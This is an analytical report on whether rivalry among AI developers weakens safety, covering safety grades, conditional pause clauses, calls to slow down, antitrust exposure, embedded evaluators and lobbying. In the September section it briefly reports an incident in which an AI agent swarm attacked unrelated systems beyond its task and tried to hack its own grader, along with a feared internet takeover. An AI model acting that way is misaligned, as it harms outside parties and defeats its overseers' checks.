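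The institute's existential safety category, which covers research on extreme risks and plans for controlling very capable AI, is the closest to the shared hazard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the summer 2025 grades, in which Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI had a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. All three improved from a very low base, but panel members still called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate".

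A firm can also weaken a particular promise without its overall grade falling. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Only OpenAI's overall grade fell.

### Scores for openness

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers reveal, using 100 indicators that cover data, computing power, risks and effects on society. The average score was 40 in December 2025, which Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant decline. The previous average was 58, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*.

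Part of that 18-point fall comes from changes in what the index measured and whom it covered. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. Both scored 14, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The other eleven companies average about 45, so these two account for roughly 5 of the 18 points. The stricter indicators account for some of the rest, but the published averages don't show how much.

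Scores on the index have also both risen and fallen. In the first edition, in 2023, the best of ten companies scored 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average in the next edition was above 54. If competition steadily pushed firms towards secrecy, something else must have outweighed it for a while, perhaps the publicity the index attracted.

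### Whether developers kept their promises

The average company in Wang and colleagues' study scored 53%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. These low scores probably reflect secrecy more than neglect, since developers have their own reasons to fund security and describing their defences in detail may help thieves.

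One indicator comes close to measuring investment. Companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues looked for documents showing that each company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, passed. OpenAI failed, although it had the highest overall score. A failure means only that the researchers found no public proof. The evidence was also difficult to judge. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the ratings before they discussed their differences.

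At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Eight had still not published a framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* came out in November 2025.

Publishing a framework is easier to verify than following it. In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said its work was in progress. These answers are hard to check, and they may reflect how strictly each company judges itself. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave low marks throughout. They thought low marks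 might be natural in such a young field, but they were more concerned that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Why a falling score doesn't prove that competition caused it

Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell in the same six months, although both were trying to catch up with the same leaders. Competition might have affected both, but it can't by itself explain why their grades moved in opposite directions. Stanford HAI similarly attributes the wide spread of transparency scores mainly to individual companies' priorities rather than industry-wide incentives.

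Laws and lawsuits also affect the scores. The Future of Life Institute noted that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which would improve their grades even if competition had the opposite effect. Fear of lawsuits discourages openness. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed records of how people use a model can reveal bias or manipulation, so a company has good reason to keep those records from potential litigants whether or not it has rivals.

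Competition can also lower a transparency score without lowering safety. A developer that stops publishing its safety methods so that rivals can't copy them may protect its users just as well as before. A company can also raise its score by publishing a long framework while shortening its tests.

Some safety work also improves the product, so developers would do it anyway. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked the topics of safety papers across the whole field. The share on understanding how models function fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The study links this change to the spread of chatbots, which need protection from abusive users. A developer that shifted its staff in the same way could report a constant safety budget while spending less of it on problems that don't yet affect customers.

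*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* identified three approaches that companies had published little about and seemed unlikely to gain much incentive to pursue. These were deliberately building small misaligned models to study how they go wrong, studying the risks when many AI systems interact, and designing systems that are safe by construction. If competition reduces safety research, it should reduce work in these areas more than work on better filters, so their budgets would be better evidence of that effect than total safety spending.

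### Disclosures that would allow a real test

A useful test would need three kinds of information from every leading developer:

- **Yearly spending on safety:** staff, computing power and money, under common definitions, with separate figures for testing, alignment research, security and safeguards.
- **Dates for each major model:** when training ended, when employees began using it widely, when outside evaluators started and finished, and when customers got access.
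- **Independent checks on promises:** a reviewer's finding on whether the developer followed its own framework.

The third already has some support. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, have committed to commissioning such reviews. Reviews would be most useful if they covered the same questions at every company.

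With the dates, researchers could compare testing times for models nearly finished when a rival made a surprise launch with testing times for models finished in quieter months. If developers usually tested for 30 days but only 20 after a surprise launch, that would be good evidence that rivalry reduces testing. Five developers with four major releases each a year would provide 100 cases in five years, enough to detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

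Spending figures would provide a further check, because pressure from rivals should reduce spending on security less than spending on long-term alignment research. If both fell together, a general shortage of money would be a more likely explanation. Researchers would also need to know how many tests each developer ran and how thorough they were, since AI systems now do some of the testing and a test that takes less time may be just as thorough.

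## Cases in which rivalry tested safety commitments

Until developers publish such records, the best evidence on how rivalry affects them comes from decisions they have explained in public. A company may loosen or tighten a safety commitment because it fears losing its lead, finds the commitment more expensive than expected, learns something about the danger, or faces pressure from politicians and the public. The wording of a commitment sometimes shows which of these mattered. A company's stated reasons are weaker evidence, since it knows that investors, staff and regulators will read them.

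### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. But even in the early versions, Anthropic warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't hold to similar ones.

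Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, included the exception in the promise itself. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The promise therefore binds Anthropic only while it believes it is well ahead of its rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety likewise rises in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors in version 3.4, in force since July.

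Anthropic (2026) wrote in announcing the change that it had learned the policy's benefits and shortcomings over two years, and that it wanted more transparency and accountability. The new version added risk reports, their outside review and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to develop an internal method of bypassing the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to bypass them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is real safety work, but Anthropic sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and can change them, and none would burden it nearly as much as a pause.

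Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case only because it had talked the most about safety. He blamed the companies for the race, arguing that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Rivalry explains Anthropic's weaker promise to pause training better than cost does. A pause is expensive for any developer, so a company worried only about the expense would have dropped the promise, but Anthropic kept it for the one situation in which rivals are no threat. Politics is also a poor explanation. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that month, but the dispute was over military uses of its models, and weakening the promise would not have settled it.

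Changed beliefs may partly explain the new wording, because even a company indifferent to profit could conclude that pausing alone does little good. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. That is a respectable reason for the change, but it still depends on the company having rivals.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had updated its own Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever other developers did. In the update, OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to check that it didn't meaningfully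 increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them too. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if everyone adopted them.

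| Developer | What triggers the exception | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Hold back from adopting its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements, after announcing it |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | Continue without delay |

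In each case, the developer itself decides whether the condition holds.

These clauses are based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If a rival releases a model that helps anyone make a biological weapon, an attacker can use that model instead of OpenAI's. OpenAI's filters would still inconvenience honest customers but would no longer stop the attack, so relaxing them would add little danger.

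This reasoning works for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, but not for loss of control, where each carelessly developed model is a separate source of danger. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A developer's carelessness therefore adds risk even when a rival is already careless. A clause limited to misuse would be much easier to defend than a general one.

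The clauses also give the least careful developer influence over the rest. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit drops if the rival lowers its own. The clauses explicitly link safeguards to rivalry, but they show how OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned to respond to a careless competitor, which is weaker evidence than a safeguard actually being withdrawn.

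### The September call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the whole AI industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, including those of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

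He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and the steps that would slow it down depended on other companies and governments.

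*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed. President Trump rejected the idea within two days.

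These replies required no sacrifice. They could still help if the race is a stag hunt, in which each firm prefers to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, but that trust depends on promises rivals can check. Altman's answer included such a promise, and Musk's didn't.

Critics doubted Anthropic's motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Trent thought slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", a barrier that protects the leader. They have a point, because a speed limit on every firm would help the leader stay ahead. Anthropic's self-interest and its stated concern for safety both led to the same proposal, so we can't tell from the proposal which one motivated the company. Altman's agreement is harder to explain as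 an attempt to protect a lead, since OpenAI had just lost first place in revenue.

A change in Amodei's beliefs probably best explains the timing of the proposal. He had rejected a pause when models were weaker, and the events he cited were recent and had alarmed other people too. Rivalry explains why the proposal calls for the demanding steps only if competitors take them as well.

### Why an agreement could be illegal

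Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that agree to slow down might therefore break the law. A company can slow down alone without violating Section 1, but in most race models this achieves the least.

A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), American engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would have to make a similar argument if they agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

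Amodei had therefore asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun several weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how four consumers used these events in a class action filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called.

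The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They want triple damages and a court order to stop the coordination. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

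The public replies are weak evidence of a contract, since nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns private contact. But several weeks of joint work could mean anything from comparing test methods to agreeing on release dates, and Stan notes that the plaintiffs have no internal documents showing which.

Other critics go further and see the waiver as the companies' real goal. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) highlights a demand that the companies stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". From the opposite side of politics, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse" but accepts that safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure.

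The suspicion that a safety pact is really a cartel is reasonable because the two can look alike. In Gan's model, the common rule sets research at the speed that maximises the developers' joint profits, as a cartel would. A pact to train new models less often would save each company billions of dollars and let it sell its existing models for longer, even if the danger turned out not to be real.

The details would help to distinguish a safety pact from a cartel, which usually needs secret terms, talks about prices or the power to keep newcomers out, none of which a safety pact needs. Anthropic's price cuts in the third quarter don't look like price fixing, though the talks seem to have begun only late in that quarter. A speed limit imposed by law would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

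Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement on speed, but it doesn't fully explain why the developers haven't slowed down. Each could have done more alone without breaking the law, and OpenAI was evidently willing to start talks without a waiver.

### Assessors inside the companies

The promise to admit outside evaluators came closest to being kept. Amodei wanted evaluators embedded in a company to check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

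Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had received employee-like access. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed range of work. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

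Redactions hinder efforts to slow a race more than they hinder checks on a company's conduct. An assessor can report that a developer skipped a promised test without revealing any trade secret. But rivals will hold back together only if each learns fairly quickly that the others aren't building a secret lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company would probably call the size of its lead confidential, and a delayed report could arrive after the lead had become decisive.

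Independence is another concern. Mills reports mistrust of safety evaluators because of their close ties to the industry and a shared pool of investors and funders. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak here, because a bank doesn't choose its supervisors or agree with them on what they may examine. The assessors are more like the New York garages in this respect, since customers chose which garage to use.

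This episode is also the best example of competition improving safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's adoption of embedded assessors fits that account, since Altman promised them within hours of Anthropic doing so. Politics may also have contributed, because the White House accord encouraged similar steps two weeks later. The practice OpenAI copied reveals some of its work to outsiders but doesn't oblige it to delay a model.

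### The November delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

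Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week training delay. It was meant mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's researchers continue their other work in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

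A waiting period achieves more, because it recurs with each new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland compared Anthropic's 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require:

| Wait before a new model may help to build the next | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
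| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. The 14-day row applies if the wait lasts throughout the takeoff period, whereas Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

The delay could also be shorter than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time and chips on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that pretending to pause would be risky after such a public statement, because an employee could expose it. Outsiders can't settle this without the dates of Anthropic's planned and actual training runs, but the METR staff inside the company might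 be able to.

Transferring staff may be a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first group's moves are indefinite. These people would otherwise have been making models more capable, so the company is giving up some speed while they remain in their new roles. It has not published the sizes of the teams they left or joined.

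Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors do not always punish restraint. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged, like Lifland, that the delay would set the company back by very little time.

Anthropic hasn't written these steps into its safety framework. The framework's version history, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026), and Amodei wrote only that the company hopes to formalise its new measures over time. Under the February wording, Anthropic must delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, so either it considered a lead of a few months significant or it did more than it had promised.

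Changed beliefs most likely caused the delay, because Amodei had described the same concerns about security and self-improvement in September. Public criticism had also grown, but pretraining had been due to start in November, so the decision may have come before that month's protests. The effect of rivalry is clearer in the length of the delay. Six weeks is short enough for a leading developer to keep most of its lead, while Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

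### The people who left and the open statement

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic days before the September essay. Coxon said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, replied that this was correct and put his own estimate of that risk above 10% within ten years. In October, Digital Market Reports covered David Robinson's departure from OpenAI. Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

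In the days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement saying that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The signatories objected that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, Nolan reports, and Coxon spoke to them.

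Two resignations can't show how safety work has changed inside a company, because people who leave are probably not typical of those who stay. Hubinger's reply is more informative. He and Coxon agreed that the danger was serious, but one stayed and the other left. They seem to disagree about whether a careful developer does more good inside the race or outside it.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60% chance when somebody else does. This calculation leaves out Anthropic's effect on how fast its competitors move. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of building it first, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 68% (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60%). But if its presence speeds up the whole industry, and that lowers the chance by more than 8 percentage points,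 Anthropic should leave.

Amodei concedes part of this point, writing that his strategy works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He defends the strategy anyway, saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't. He objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the first race makes up for the second.

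## Lobbying, election money and other routes to influence

Anthropic and OpenAI also compete in politics. Neither had a federal lobbyist four years ago, yet by June 2026 groups tied to the two companies were paying for opposing ads in a Manhattan congressional race. Their rivalry may have caused this growth in political activity, but big companies usually lobby once a government can help or hurt them, even if they have no competitors.

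### When rivalry should raise political spending

Some political benefits go to a whole industry. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $1 billion and be worth $20 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $6 billion and the industry would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But hardly anyone would give up a day to lobby for $20, while each developer has reason to spend millions to stop the rule. Five companies can also organise much more easily than 300 million people.

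This advantage comes from concentration, and rivalry probably weakens it. A single developer facing the whole $5 billion loss would get the full benefit of its own lobbying, but each of five rivals may hope the others will pay for it.

Rivalry matters more when one company's gain is another's loss, as with a government contract, a scarce connection to the power grid or a rule that burdens only some products. In the simplest economic model of such a contest, n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of everything they spend. Each keeps spending until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar. In equilibrium, each spends

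V(n − 1)/n²

A company with no competitor spends nothing. Two competitors each spend a quarter of the prize, and five each spend 16%, for a total of 80% of the prize.

Real companies spend far less than the formula predicts. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* describes an agreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. If a fifth of that were profit, two competitors would each spend $10 million to win it under the formula. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on all its federal lobbying in 2025. The formula therefore predicts amounts poorly, but it does explain why an extra competitor can raise total spending.

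Companies' spending may also cancel out when they want opposite things. If one side spends $20 million for a bill and the other spends $20 million against it, each has an even chance in this model, just as if each had spent $2 million. But their spending doesn't cancel out on anything they both want, such as more electricity for data centres, and groups without money have little part in the contest.

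### What the companies spend on lobbying

American companies report their federal lobbying every quarter. The 2026 figures below come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The late 2025 figures come mainly from two other Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

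| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.36 million | $0.56 million | $3.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Third, 2025 | $1.0 million | $0.92 million | $3.6 million | $5.8 million |
| Fourth, 2025 | $1.1 million | $0.89 million | $3.4 million | $6.5 million |
| First, 2026 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $2.9 million | $7.1 million |
| Second, 2026 | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | $6.0 million |

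Anthropic's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from the Washington Examiner, whose count of spending is slightly higher than Axios' and shows a small fall from the previous quarter. Axios' headline about Anthropic outspending OpenAI refers to the first quarter of 2026, when both companies spent record amounts, but Anthropic was already slightly ahead in the third quarter of 2025. A year before that, OpenAI spent about twice as much as Anthropic, $430,000 against $220,000 (Axios, 2024).

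*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any big technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that quarter, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. POGO evidently counts more spending than Axios does. Its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the three companies' reported figures add up to $4.4 million. The trend is more reliable than any comparison between the two sets of figures.

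The developers still spend little on lobbying compared with the older technology companies or with their own revenue. Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $5,900 of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work across all industries in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

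### Why the developers' lobbying grew

If each company had to match its rivals' lobbying, spending should have risen at all of them. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's more than doubled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Google's rose by about 12% and Meta's by 3%, compared with the figures Axios (2025) reported a year earlier. Google and Meta compete in the same market, so their small increases count against matching as the main cause. They don't rule it out, because each filing gives a single total for all subjects. Meta's $8 million quarter in early 2025 came as it faced a major antitrust case, Axios (2025) noted, and both Google and Meta could have moved lobbyists from other subjects to AI without spending more.

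The government's actions better explain the recent growth in lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude and reported lobbying on defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its models offline while it negotiated. OpenAI also set a lobbying record in a quarter when the government delayed its latest model. A developer with no competitors would have lobbied over these decisions too.

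But Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled during 2025, before the Pentagon dispute became public. By then the company was much larger and Congress was considering many more AI bills. POGO cites a count of at least 99 in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. The company's size and the additional bills could explain this early increase in spending, even if rivalry played no part.

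The companies also share some of their lobbyists. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia in the second quarter. Of these, 31 worked for lobbying firms that represented at least two of the six. A company would probably not share a lobbying firm with a competitor it saw as its main political enemy, so on many subjects these companies may have little reason to fight each other.

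### Spending, access and decisions

Nvidia is the clearest case of heavy lobbying followed by a major decision in the company's favour. American export rules kept it from selling its best AI chips to China, which cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 the company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed the ban in July and lifted it in December. According to Bloomberg Government, lawmakers also dropped a provision from the annual defence bill that would have limited such sales.

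Nvidia's spending, its access and the decision to allow the sales are all on record, but their order doesn't prove that one led to the next. The administration may have had its own reasons for the decision. The size of the budget also doesn't show that Nvidia expected lobbying to be decisive. If $4.9 million raised the chance of winning back $50 billion in sales by just a tenth of a percentage point, it would have added $50 million in expected sales, so a company would have reason to lobby even if lobbying almost never worked.

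AI executives' access to government is easier to document than its effect on policy. Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sit on a White House advisory council on AI, along with Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Issue One also reports that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026. If that account is right, it is evidence that access affected one decision, though a narrow one about child safety rather than catastrophic risk. Determining whether access changed the content of AI rules would require evidence from inside the drafting process.

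### Election money

The developers and their investors have put far more into elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money goes to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and a few executives and investors had given more than $180 million to such committees and related groups by late September. The centre, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, compares this to the cryptocurrency industry's heavy election spending to fend off regulation.

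Leading the Future is the largest of the new networks. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It says it wants Congress to set one national standard for AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its purpose as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI has distanced itself from Brockman's support, though news reports often call the network OpenAI's committee.

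Public First, on the other side, backs candidates who favour safety rules. It is run by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Anthropic has given Public First's network $40 million in two equal donations, the second in late July 2026 (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The total is about eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Meta has pledged tens of millions of dollars to its own political committees (Minkin, 2025).

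*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a tally of spending by late June, when groups that want stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that want lighter ones $22 million. The groups favouring stricter rules had put about two thirds of their money into a single race. Outside that race, the groups favouring lighter rules had spent more, roughly $14 million against $9 million. These figures don't support a claim made to POGO by the head of a nonprofit that favours more oversight, who said "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

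The two sides have openly responded to each other, which is the best evidence that rivalry drives political spending. In 2024, Anthropic tentatively supported an amended California safety bill, which the governor vetoed, and it later endorsed other state laws. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state regulation, arguing that it would produce a patchwork of laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for such laws. Carson then founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, said he joined in because of "OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates.

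It's less clear that the rivalry is commercial. Carson told Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, that the fight was between two philosophical movements. He said he had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave anything. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in 2021 partly because they disagreed about safety, when neither company had much of a market to compete for. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it would gain from light regulation even if those companies had no competitors.

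Some lawmakers think Anthropic's aim is commercial. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". As with its call to slow down, Anthropic could make the same donations for commercial gain or out of concern for safety. The text of the laws it supports is better evidence of its motive, particularly whether complying would cost Anthropic more or less than it would cost smaller developers.

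### What one Manhattan race can show

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophes. Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted a weaker version, which became law. When Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, the group made him its main target.

It spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores before the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, while groups with ties to Anthropic and its investors spent $19.3 million supporting him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. City & State (2026) cites $18 million in support. Bores lost with 35.0% of the vote to 39.1% for Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

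The side that spent more than twice as much lost, but that doesn't show that money didn't matter. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports. If the attacks on Bores count as help for Lasher, the two men had almost equal backing, at $18.2 million and $19.3 million. Lasher was also the retiring congressman's chosen successor and the favourite to win.

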